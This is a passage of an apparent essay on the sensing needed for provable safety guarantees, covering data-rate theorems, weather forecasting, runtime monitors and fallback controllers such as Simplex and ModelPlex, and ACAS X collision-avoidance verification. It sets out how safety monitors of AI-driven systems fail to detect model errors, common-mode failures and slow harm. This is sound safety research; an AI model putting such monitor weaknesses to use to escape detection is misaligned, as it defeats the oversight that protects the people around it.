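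Suppose the balancing robot is safe at any tilt of up to 1 degree either way. If two slightly different tilts receive the same corrections, the gap between them doubles at each step. Over T steps, a single plan can therefore keep the robot safe only for starting tilts within a band 1/2ᵀ as wide as the safe region, so the controller needs at least 2ᵀ plans. Choosing among 2ᵀ plans takes T bits, or one bit per step, as in the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (2017) extends the idea to systems whose response the controller can't fully predict, which is closer to the situation of a robot among pedestrians, and proves that the entropy is again a tight lower bound on the data rate.

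A specification with no tolerance can create a need for data even without instability. Yao (2026), in *Invariance Entropy in the Dust*, constructed a system in which small differences never grow. Its starting state contains an endless sequence of plus and minus signs, and the safe set is so thin that the control has to match one sign per unit of time to stay exactly inside it. Covering every possible sequence of T signs takes 2ᵀ plans, so the controller needs one bit per unit of time indefinitely. But the effect of a wrong sign fades exponentially with time. If the specification tolerates any deviation, however small, the controller needs only a limited number of signs at the start, and the long-run data rate falls to zero. Nobody would build this system, but it is a good argument against specifications with no tolerance, which can require endless data about differences too small for any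 sensor to detect.

### What the minimum leaves out

These results count only the bits that reach the controller, and a sensor usually has to collect far more. If a robot updates a pedestrian's position every 0.2 seconds and wants to keep it accurate to within 10 centimetres, the radius of the area where the pedestrian could be might grow from 0.1 to 1.1 metres between updates. The area would then grow by a factor of 121, so each update would need at least 7 bits, which comes to 35 bits per second. An ordinary high-definition colour camera taking five pictures a second produces about 250 million bits per second before compression. Almost all of this is irrelevant to the pedestrian's position, but the robot has to search the picture to find out that a pedestrian is there.

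The theorem assumes someone has already chosen the variables that matter. In an open environment, choosing them may be the hardest part, and recording everything looks safest.

It also assumes that the controller knows the rules. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (Okano and Ishii, 2014) analyzes the case where the controller knows them only roughly. In the simplest version, there is one variable, and the controller knows that the growth factor λ lies within ε of some central value. For a central value of 2, the paper's formula gives the following requirements.

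| ε | Range of the growth factor | Bits per step if the factor is known to be the largest in the range | Bits per step if the factor is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 1.65 to 2.35 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 to 2.99 | 1.58 | 3.09 |
| 1 or more | 1 or less, to 3 or more | 1.58 or more | No rate is enough |

A controller needs more data when it doesn't know the rule than when it knows it faces the worst rule in the range. Even if it measures the tilt perfectly, it doesn't know exactly how much the tilt will grow, so its best correction can miss by up to ε times the tilt. Once ε reaches 1, the miss can be as large as the original tilt, and no amount of detail about the tilt will help, which explains the last row. The controllers in Okano and Ishii's analysis don't learn the growth factor from experience. A controller that did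 could manage with less data if the factor stayed the same long enough to learn it.

Nonlinear systems, which include most real ones, have no such simple formula. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that settling at a point, staying inside a set and recovering from any starting point are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems, whereas similar methods handle all three in linear ones. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* adds that a machine can remain perfectly predictable after a fault while following the wrong path. For example, a controller can track a robot's position exactly while the robot drives into the road.

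So the minimum data rate is useful mainly for ruling out sensors. No controller can keep the system safe if its sensor can't supply that rate, but a system that meets it may still fail because the model is wrong or leaves something out.

### What weather forecasters measure

Weather forecasting shows how much sensing it takes to keep a model of an open, chaotic system current. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million available to its main forecasting system, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues in *From space to forecast*. Most come from around 90 satellite instruments, and the rest from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. To update its picture of the atmosphere, ECMWF adjusts its previous short-range forecast to fit the new observations. Modigliani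 and colleagues explain that without this adjustment, forecasts would soon get worse and end up little better than a guess based on the local climate.

Even with all this data, forecast accuracy falls quickly with lead time. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that the centre's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone position are off by slightly less than 150 kilometres on average, a record low. Climate Impact Company's *Operational/AI Model Verification Report, North America, Past 30 Days* scores forecasts for days 1 to 5 at 0.95 to 1, where 1 is perfect. It rates forecasts for days 6 to 10 about 75% as good, and those for days 11 to 15 about 50%. The North American figures come from a commercial forecaster and cover a short period, so they are a rough guide.

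Weather forecasts have improved steadily but slowly. Slides from ECMWF (2025) show that a seven-day forecast in 2020 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2000, so two decades of better satellites, computers and models added two days. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AI models have since cut medium-range errors by a further 5–15%. But ECMWF's advisory committee found no statistically robust improvement in the centre's predictions of unusually warm summers and cold winters three to four weeks ahead.

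Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. More recent estimates are a little higher. One study that Vonich and Hakim cite found that starting measurements ten times as accurate as today's would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days. Others, which used one run of a model to predict another run of the same model, found limits of 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

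Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, until each forecast came as close as possible to the weather that actually followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and in a more precise version of the experiment the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. The same adjusted states cut the errors of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21% at best, which suggests that many of the adjustments had compensated for faults in GraphCast.

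The experiment shows that a model can forecast the weather a month ahead from certain starting states. But Vonich and Hakim needed to know the outcome to find those states, and no one yet knows whether they can be found in time for a real forecast. A safety guarantee would have the same difficulty, because the operator has to issue it before the events it covers.

Some of the 60 million daily observations matter more than others. Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues at ECMWF (2026) removed one type of observation at a time from six months of past forecasts, for both the centre's physics-based system and its AI system, which starts from the same estimate of the current weather. Forecasts worsened most in the northern hemisphere without any measurements from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and ships, and in the southern hemisphere without the satellites' microwave data. Either loss made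 the AI system's five-day forecast only about as good as one made six hours earlier with all the data.

Six hours is surprisingly little, probably because different instruments measure overlapping things. An operator of some other system might also find that many of its sensors add little. But the result is limited as evidence about guarantees, because it is an average over many forecasts and a guarantee has to hold on the worst day. The experiments also never removed several types of observation at once. Losing some data did far more damage to an early version of another ECMWF system, which learns directly from observations without a physics-based model. In some cases, the damage was up to a hundred times as great as in the physics-based system.

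Relying on so many instruments also means relying on their owners. Florian Pappenberger, ECMWF's director general, told AFP (via SpaceDaily) that cuts announced in the United States had not affected operations so far, but that losing observations would worry any forecaster.

Weather monitoring is encouraging in one respect, because it gives a continuous picture of the whole planet from hundreds of millions of observations a day, hardly any of which concern an identifiable person. The amount of data a model needs is therefore a poor measure of how intrusive the monitoring is. A single camera on a residential street collects far less data than a weather satellite network and reveals much more about the people who live there.

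### When the rules change

A learned weather model can go out of date even though the laws of physics don't change. Haiden and colleagues found that AI weather models tend to lose their advantage over physics-based ones unless their developers retrain them on recent data. Bormann and colleagues report that when ECMWF tested its AI system with a new, more accurate estimate of the current weather before an upgrade in 2026, the forecasts became significantly worse. The AI had learned from data with slightly different characteristics, and the developers had to train it further before it could benefit. Better sensing can therefore make a learned model worse, so an operator who replaces a sensor may have to verify the whole system again.

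On a pavement, the rules also change. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that conditions will drift from those in the data, partly because powerful AI systems will create situations that nobody has seen before. They want people to be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts of a world model while the system is running.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) goes further and proposes making verification a continuous part of learning. As the agent works, it learns to predict its surroundings and builds a simplified version of its model that a verifier can analyse. The verifier calculates by what margin the agent meets its specification in that simplified model, and keeps an estimate of how well the model matches reality in different places. If the safety margin falls below a threshold, the verifier can reject risky changes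 to the agent's behaviour, send the agent to explore critical areas or request more data. The agent then refines its model, and the verifier checks it again.

The paper's example is a robot that carries packages around a busy warehouse without hitting workers or other robots. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot might find a shortcut that looks fast and, according to its model, safe. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified, because the model contains almost no data from it and forklifts may be driving there. If something later blocks a corridor, a language model revises the specification and writes a new model of the warehouse as a program. A verifier checks the program and returns any counterexamples for correction, and the robot uses the corrected version to plan a route around the blockage.

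Delgrange also draws on safe policy improvement. The system keeps every model that is consistent with the data so far, rather than a single learned one, and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement in all of them. This rule suits a changing environment because gaps in the data automatically make the system more cautious. However, existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general settings.

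Parts of this proposal exist, but the whole is a research agenda, and the paper reports no experiments with it. It acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, repeated verification may be too slow, and errors could build up as models and specifications drift.

Certifying the shortcut also has a drawback, because somebody has to record the forklift traffic there, including when and how particular employees drive. The robot can collect that data by going there itself, at some risk, or the operator can install sensors where the robot doesn't yet work. Either way, monitoring has to expand before the robot's working area can. A warehouse operator can tell its employees what it is recording and why, but this is much harder with people passing through a public street.

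### Shorter guarantees or more measurement

The guarantee horizon is how long a guarantee holds before the operator must renew it. With a short horizon, less can change before the next renewal, so the model can be narrower and the robot can do more. Each renewal needs fresh data, and the effort of collecting the data depends on what they describe.

For positions, the safe-distance formula of Mitsch and colleagues gives the trade-off between how often a robot senses and how much space it needs. In a street where nobody moves faster than 5 m/s, a robot with the same speed, brakes and acceleration as before needs a gap of 5.3 metres if it takes a reading and reacts every 0.1 seconds. If it does so only once a second, it needs 14.8 metres. Ten times as many readings therefore let it work in much tighter spaces, and it can delete each reading almost immediately.

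The robot can also space out its readings when nothing is close. If the nearest person is 50 metres away, the two can approach each other at no more than 6.5 m/s, so that person can't come within 5.3 metres for nearly seven seconds. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) uses a similar idea for communication. The sensor sends nothing until the system is about to break its performance limit. This reduces messages but not necessarily observation, because something still has to track how close the system is to that limit. Similarly, while the delivery robot ignores the distant pedestrian, it still has to watch any doorway from which somebody else might appear.

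The horizon also has a lower limit, because a guarantee must last long enough for the system to reach a safe state if the operator can't renew it. For a slow robot that can simply stop, this takes about a second. For a system that controls a power grid or a patient's medication, it could take hours, and the model has to stay accurate throughout.

Rules take much more sensing to renew than positions, because the evidence for them is statistical. A fleet of 100 robots that measures 20,000 people a day would take 150 days to collect the three million measurements needed to show that fewer than one passer-by in a million exceeds the assumed top speed. If traffic patterns change every month, most of that data will be out of date. In 30 days the fleet can measure only 600,000 people, which is enough to show a rate below one in 200,000.

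To renew the stricter guarantee every month, the operator would have to measure 100,000 people a day, five times as many as now. Halving the horizon again would double that number. The operator can avoid this by accepting the weaker guarantee, or by assuming a top speed so high that monthly changes don't matter and having the robot keep a greater distance from everyone. An operator who wants both a strict guarantee and a robot that can work close to people will need more sensors on the street for as long as the robot is in service.

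## Can a system detect that its model has failed?

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an extra line of defence that might need less sensing than keeping a whole world model up to date. A runtime monitor would check the model's predictions and switch to a fallback controller when they fail. The operator would then have to watch only the variables the proof depends on.

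Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2024 position paper, illustrates the idea with developers who want to be sure that nobody can beat their chess program within n moves. Human testers might miss a winning strategy, so the developers could instead train a second network to predict the effect of each move, estimate how often it is wrong, and verify that the program can't lose within n moves according to that network. During a game, a monitor checks each prediction against the board and shuts the program down if one is false. Skalse calls this a toy example, and few open environments have all the advantages that make chess easy to monitor: the whole board is visible, a wrong prediction shows up on the next move, and abandoning a game hurts nobody.

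### Handing over to a fallback

Engineers have used fallback controllers since the 1990s in a design called the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes how an unverified advanced controller normally runs the system, while a certified decision module monitors the system's state and can switch to a certified baseline controller. The module has to switch early because a moving machine can't change course instantly.

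The difficulty is proving in advance that the baseline controller will always succeed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking a specific escape plan in every control cycle:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller adds a series of further commands meant to bring the system to safety.
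3. The decision module tests the whole sequence on a model of the system. If the model includes uncertainty, the module calculates every state the system could reach.
4. If the sequence is safe at every step, and stays safe when the system repeats the last command forever, the module stores it. Otherwise, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the sequence from the previous cycle.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the cycle begins again.

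In the safety proof, the system starts with a safe plan, such as standing still, and the module only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan. The system therefore always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers are faulty.

Ammann likes this design because each action only has to leave the system recoverable, so the advanced controller may need checking over only about two time steps. For example, before the delivery robot accelerates for a tenth of a second, the module needs to establish only that the robot could still brake in time afterwards, not where it will be in ten minutes.

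Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. Twelve robots crossed to the opposite side of a circle, and the module rejected the proposed plan ten times. The robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. In another test, neural networks based on an existing collision-avoidance system let two of three F-16s pass within 175 feet of each other. With the black-box design, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500.

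However, the simulated aircraft obeyed the same equations that the decision module used for its checks. The tests therefore show that the design can handle bad controllers, but not a bad model. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their method for uncertain systems assumes an accurate model.

### Deriving the checks from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that starts from a verified model and works out which measurements would show that the real system is still behaving as the model allows.

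Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. It holds at most m litres and currently contains x. A controller chooses the flow f in litres per second, with negative values for draining, and chooses again within ε seconds. A theorem prover shows that the tank stays within its limits if every choice satisfies

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The simplest monitor, an alarm that sounds when the tank overflows, would react too late, so ModelPlex tests whether any run of the model could lead from the previous reading to the current one. The theorem prover reduces this question to arithmetic that a computer can check quickly. The flow must be in the permitted range, no more than ε seconds may have passed, and the new level must equal the old level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time. In practice, the last check needs some slack for effects the model leaves out.

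The method produces three monitors. Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 9.5 litres and the controller decides once a second.

- The controller monitor checks each command before the valves move. Here it would block any inflow above 0.5 litres per second.
- The model monitor checks what happened afterwards. If the inflow was 0.4 litres per second and the tank gained only 0.2 litres in a second, there may be a leak that the model doesn't include.
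- The prediction monitor checks whether a command would still be safe if the real tank departed from the model by up to a stated amount before the next reading.

The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor can only detect a deviation after it has happened. The guarantee no longer requires the model to be exactly right, but it does require somebody to establish how wrong the model can become within one cycle. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the error could be of any size.

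*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives an example of a monitor exposing a bad assumption. Its model of a bouncing ball assumes, to keep the proof simple, that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground. Any real ball loses some speed and so violates the monitor. Platzer also describes systems that keep several models, much as Delgrange proposes, and take only actions that all of them allow. This is safe only if at least one of the models is right.

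*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors don't reveal the exact state. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turned verified monitors into programs and tried them on ordinary robot hardware.

ModelPlex supports the claim that only relevant variables need watching, because it produces a list of them. For the tank, the list is the level, the flow and the time. But even a short list can require intrusive monitoring. Suppose the delivery robot's proof assumes that nobody moves faster than 5 m/s, and the robot's position readings are accurate to within 10 centimetres. In a tenth of a second, a person should move at most 50 centimetres. Two readings can be off by a combined 20 centimetres, so to avoid false alarms, the robot can raise an alarm only when someone appears to have moved more than 70 centimetres.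 Somebody moving at 9 m/s could escape detection, because errors might make 90 centimetres look like 70. If the robot compares readings a full second apart, only people moving at up to 5.4 m/s can escape detection. To detect small violations, the robot has to track each passer-by for longer.

### Is monitoring pointless if there is a guarantee?

A comment under Ammann's reply, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, dismisses sound overapproximations but calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!"

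The usual answer is that the guarantee is conditional. The proof establishes that if the model is right, the probability of harm is at most some number δ. The monitor checks whether the model is right. Mitsch and Platzer are frank about this, and write that if the real system doesn't fit the model, "all bets are off". If a timely switch to the fallback always prevents harm, the overall risk is

P(harm) ≤ δ + P(the model fails and the fallback doesn't take over in time)

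Suppose δ is 1 in 10,000 and the model fails in 1% of deployments. Without a monitor, the limit on the risk is about 1 in 100. A monitor that triggers the fallback in time in 90% of failures reduces the limit to about 1 in 900. This is a large improvement, but the limit is still eleven times δ, and most of it comes from failures that the monitor doesn't catch in time, which the original proof doesn't cover.

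The objection does work against the stronger claim that a model is certainly a sound overapproximation. Anyone certain of that has no reason to monitor the model, because an alarm could never be justified. Anyone who installs a monitor concedes that the model might be wrong. Another commenter argues that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer if the approach is only one imperfect layer of protection among several. That criticism of the name seems right, at least where nobody can quantify the second term. How small that term can be depends largely on how quickly a monitor detects a failure.

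### Detecting that a probability is wrong

A single observation can refute a model that rules it out, but if the model only makes the observation unlikely, the monitor has to collect evidence. The monitor can't simply repeat an ordinary statistical test, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses monitors with a much stronger property. If the model is right, the probability that a monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most a chosen number α, however long the system runs. The model can be robust, meaning that it gives ranges instead of single probabilities, and the real values may vary within those ranges from step to step.

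The method tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets everything on each observation. Every bet must be fair, meaning that the gambler can't expect to make money under any probabilities the model allows. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 5%. If the model is right, the probability of this is at most 5%. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would have more than 1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

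If the model is wrong, a good bet makes the wealth grow exponentially. When its logarithm grows by g per observation on average, the alarm comes after about

ln(1/α)/g

observations. In the paper's example, an agent moves along a line of cells, and according to the model each move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. In reality, a wind that the model leaves out raises the success rate to 95% for moves to the right. One fair bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. At the highest success rate the model allows, the average result is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the gambler slowly loses. With the wind, g is about 0.045, and the alarm comes after about 67 moves.

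The gambler doesn't know about the wind in advance and has to learn which bets pay. Kurečka and colleagues show, for an agent that tries to move left 90% of the time, that the information available to the monitor makes a large difference.

| What the monitor uses | Approximate steps before the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true effect of the wind, known in advance | 130 |
| The agent's position and the model's predictions | 350 |
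| Only how probable each outcome was in the model | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and direction | 2,100 |

The monitor in the third row fails completely if the agent tries both directions equally often. The wind makes failures too rare in one direction and too common in the other, so the errors cancel out in the total.

Kurečka and colleagues ran 925 simulated test cases in 23 environments. False alarms stayed below 5% in every case where the real behaviour fitted the model. Their main design missed the mismatch in 5.0% of the runs where an ideal monitor with full knowledge detected one. Two earlier types of monitor missed it in 15.8% and 21.5% of those runs. In the grid environments, adding the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of detections. Monitoring one more variable can therefore improve detection more than monitoring the same ones for longer, if somebody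 knows which variable to add.

### From 1% to 2%

Suppose the delivery robot's model assumes that at most 1 in 100 pedestrians step into the robot's path. A school opens nearby, and the rate rises to 2 in 100. The best bet for detecting this change multiplies the wealth by 2 when somebody steps out and by about 0.99 when nobody does. Its g is about 0.0039, so with an α of 5% the alarm comes after about 770 pedestrians.

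| Real rate | Pedestrians before the alarm | How many step out | How many the model allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 61,000 | 670 | 610 |
| 2% | 770 | 15 | 8 |
| 5% | 73 | 4 | Fewer than 1 |
| 10% | 21 | 2 | Fewer than 1 |

If the robot meets 100 pedestrians a day, it runs for about eight days before the monitor detects that people are stepping out at twice the certified rate. A hundred robots that share their data would detect the change on the first day, but about 15 people would still step out before the alarm. If the rate of a rarer event doubles from one in a million to two in a million, the monitor needs about 7.8 million observations and, again, about 15 events. Fifteen events are acceptable if each is a pedestrian who makes the robot brake, but not if each is a serious injury.

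These figures are optimistic because they assume that the gambler already knows what to bet on and that the change came before monitoring began. If the gambler had been making the same bet for 10,000 pedestrians while the model was still right, they would have lost nearly all their wealth, and the alarm would come about 8,700 observations after the change. The operator can reduce this delay by dividing the initial wealth into 365 parts and starting to bet with a new part each day. The part that starts on the day of the change then has to grow 7,300-fold before the alarm sounds, which takes about 2,300 observations.

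### Estimating the risk before an accident

A monitor for serious harm has to react to warning signs rather than wait for 15 injuries. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that use recent sensor readings to estimate the probability of an accident in the near future.

One of their examples is an autonomous aeroplane coming in to land while vehicles cross the runway. The aeroplane's cameras don't show exactly where the vehicles are. The monitor therefore uses a hidden Markov model, in which the real situation moves between states the monitor can't see, and each state produces each possible reading with some probability. As in other robust models, each probability of moving from one state to another is given as a range, which narrows as training data accumulate. The monitor reports the highest risk given by any combination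 of values within these ranges.

Some situations are rare, so the range between their highest and lowest risk estimates stays wide for a long time. The training procedure searches for sensor readings with wide ranges and collects more examples of similar situations.

In a test where one robot watched another, an ordinary hidden Markov model with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases. The version with probability ranges almost always overestimated it, as intended. In all but one of the smaller tests, the version with ranges also missed fewer dangerous situations than the best possible estimate from the same readings, with only a modest number of false alarms.

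The exception was a snakes-and-ladders game from which the researchers had withheld some variables. Training also didn't finish within 12 hours on the largest airport example, and on the next largest, every method's estimates were far from the best possible.

The training data also affect how much world monitoring is needed. Training requires the vehicles' true positions as well as the camera images. A simulator supplies those positions automatically and can generate rare situations on demand. At a real airport, somebody would have to install more accurate sensors on the ground and wait for near misses.

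### What monitors miss

No monitor can respond to something that has no effect on the variables it measures. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better-calibrated probabilities don't help here, because a hazard that the model can't represent has no probability to correct. Their example is a car turning left across traffic when something blocks its view. The crossing is most likely empty, but a pedestrian might be hidden behind the obstacle. The car can creep forward to get a better view, or wait. They propose that the system check before each action whether it has enough evidence, and gather more or hold back if it doesn't. The paper doesn't test this proposal, which would often require more sensing, such as a roadside camera that can see behind the obstacle.

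Slow harm is also hard to detect, because each step can look acceptable. Ma and colleagues describe a car that merges a little too assertively. It hits nobody, but the drivers behind it brake, and the disturbance grows further back. The car's sensors may show a safe manoeuvre. To detect the harm, somebody would have to watch the traffic behind the car for several minutes and connect the braking to the merge.

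Detection may come too late when harm is irreversible. A monitor that needs 15 events to detect a failure can't prevent permanent damage from the first one. Ma and colleagues recommend that a system resolve critical uncertainties before taking any irreversible action, and wait or use a backup plan if it can't.

A monitor can also fail together with the controller it is supposed to check. If mud covers the delivery robot's only camera, the controller detects no pedestrian, the model predicts that the pavement will stay empty, and the next picture appears to confirm the prediction. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns of such common-mode failures in systems whose world model shares data and internal representations with the part that chooses actions. It adds that an evaluator provides only weak evidence unless it is sufficiently independent of the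 system it evaluates.

Even a small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects both, such as fog, both miss about one pedestrian in 20,000, or 50 times as many. An operator who wants an independent monitor therefore needs a different kind of sensor, perhaps radar alongside a camera, and so collects more data about the same street.

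Finally, detection helps only if the system can then do something safe. The delivery robot can usually stop safely, but not on a tram line. In the F-16 simulations, the initial fallback was for every aircraft to circle indefinitely, but real aircraft would run out of fuel. Ma and colleagues point out that a walking robot with a heavy load may have to regain its balance before it can wait.

The fallback may also depend on the assumption that has just failed. Suppose the delivery robot reaches an icy stretch and its monitor detects that the brakes are much weaker than the model assumes. The fallback is to brake. At 1.5 m/s, the robot stops within 0.6 metres if it brakes at 2 m/s², as the proof assumes, but it needs almost 2.3 metres if the ice reduces its braking to 0.5 m/s². The robot can rely on its fallback only if the proof allowed for ice, or if it detects the ice before it has to stop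 for somebody.

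## What do aircraft and driverless cars have to sense?

Airliners and driverless cars already travel among people their operators don't control, and engineers have proved theorems about how both can keep their distance. Aircraft detect each other mainly through radio signals that regulators require them to send, while a driverless car uses its own sensors and requires nothing from the people around it.

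### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells the crew to climb or descend if another aircraft is about to come too close. ACAS X, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) project, is its planned successor. Both are a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have failed. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) gives the typical warning time as 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. If two airliners approach each other at a combined speed of 1,000 knots, or about 510 m/s, the warning comes when they are 10 to 20 kilometres apart.

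TCAS follows handwritten rules and projects each aircraft forward in a straight line. As Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), this contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb, but the pilot followed the air traffic controller's instructions to descend and hit another aircraft that was descending as TCAS had advised. The rules did not allow for a pilot doing the opposite of what TCAS advised, so TCAS never reversed its advice to the other crew.

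ACAS X looks up its advice in a table, which a computer works out in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave. For each situation and each possible piece of advice, the model gives the probability of every situation that could come next. It also assigns costs. A near collision costs a great deal, and an alert costs a little because it disturbs the crew. The computer fills in the table backwards from the moment of a possible collision, using

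J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from situation s, c is the immediate cost of advice a, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near collision and 10 to an alert. If an alert would cut the chance of a near collision from 0.5% to 0.05%, the expected penalty is 50 without the alert and 15 with it, so the system alerts the crew. If an alert would cut the chance from 0.02% to 0.01%, the expected penalty is 2 without the alert and 11 with it, so the system stays silent. In flight, the system takes new measurements every second, estimates how likely the other aircraft is to be in each possible position, and picks the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

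In the second example, the system accepts twice the risk to avoid disturbing the crew. This is sensible, because a system that alerts too often is no use to pilots, but it means the table isn't a safety guarantee.

### What the proofs covered and found

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the developers to find out when the advice is provably safe. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. For each piece of advice, they worked out the relative positions and speeds from which it is safe. They then proved with a theorem prover that no near collision follows, under these assumptions:

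- The sensors report positions and velocities exactly.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed.
- The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn.
- The pilot begins to obey within 5 seconds and then changes vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more.

Next, they compared these safe regions with ACAS X's advice at all 648.6 billion points in its table. Assuming a 3-second delay, at 97.7% of the points either the advice was provably safe or no provably safe advice was available. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, ACAS X's advice failed the test although a provably safe alternative existed.

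In one of these cases, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and 1,200 feet apart vertically. The lower one is climbing and the higher one is descending, both at 3,000 feet per minute. Without an alert, they would pass through each other's altitude while still well apart horizontally. ACAS X tells the climbing pilot to stop climbing, and about 20 seconds later the descending aircraft comes down almost on top of the other. Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers then began improving that estimate.

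Many of the 15 billion failures were less serious, because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. When Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) allowed for such corrections in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, between 32 million and 899 million failures remained, depending on how they assumed pilots would react. They also report that the developers had independently found one of the faults in simulation, without a proof. They describe the comparison as a thorough test that falls short of verification, because they hadn't checked the advice ACAS X gives when it interpolates between the points in its table.

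The assumption that the other aircraft flies straight is especially doubtful, since a pilot who sees a collision coming will probably try to avoid it. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game. They proved that some response avoids a collision whatever the other pilot does within stated limits. The limits are necessary because a much more agile aircraft could force a collision. To set them, the system has to know what type of aircraft the other one is, so the stronger guarantee requires more facts about others, as it did for the delivery robot.

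### What aircraft have to broadcast

Early designers of collision-avoidance systems wanted each aircraft to find others with its own radar. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, this worked badly, partly because the echoes gave a poor estimate of the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS instead sends a radio query, and a device called a transponder on the other aircraft replies with its altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the time the reply takes. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

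ACAS X can also use ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), in which an aircraft works out its own position, usually by satellite, and broadcasts it to everyone in range. ADS-B Out transmits the position, and ADS-B In receives other aircraft's broadcasts.

Since January 2020, US rules have required ADS-B Out in high-altitude airspace, around busy airports and in most airspace above 10,000 feet (eCFR, *ATC transponder and altitude reporting equipment and use*). Much low-level flying far from large airports is outside the requirement. Gliders, balloons and aircraft without an engine-driven electrical system are exempt in part of the covered airspace, and the FAA can let aircraft on sensitive government missions switch off their transmitters. Drones normally must not transmit unless they are flying under a flight plan and their operators are in contact with air traffic control.

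eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* sets minimum standards for the signal.

| Feature | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Broadcasts while moving | Position and velocity at least once a second |
| Broadcasts while parked at an airport | Position at least every 5 seconds |
| Accuracy of position | Within 0.05 nautical miles (93 m) |
| Accuracy of velocity | Within 10 m/s |
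| Radius that should contain the true position | Under 0.2 nautical miles (370 m), with at most a 1 in 10 million chance of being outside it |
| Age of the position when sent | At most 2 seconds, of which at most 0.6 may go uncorrected |

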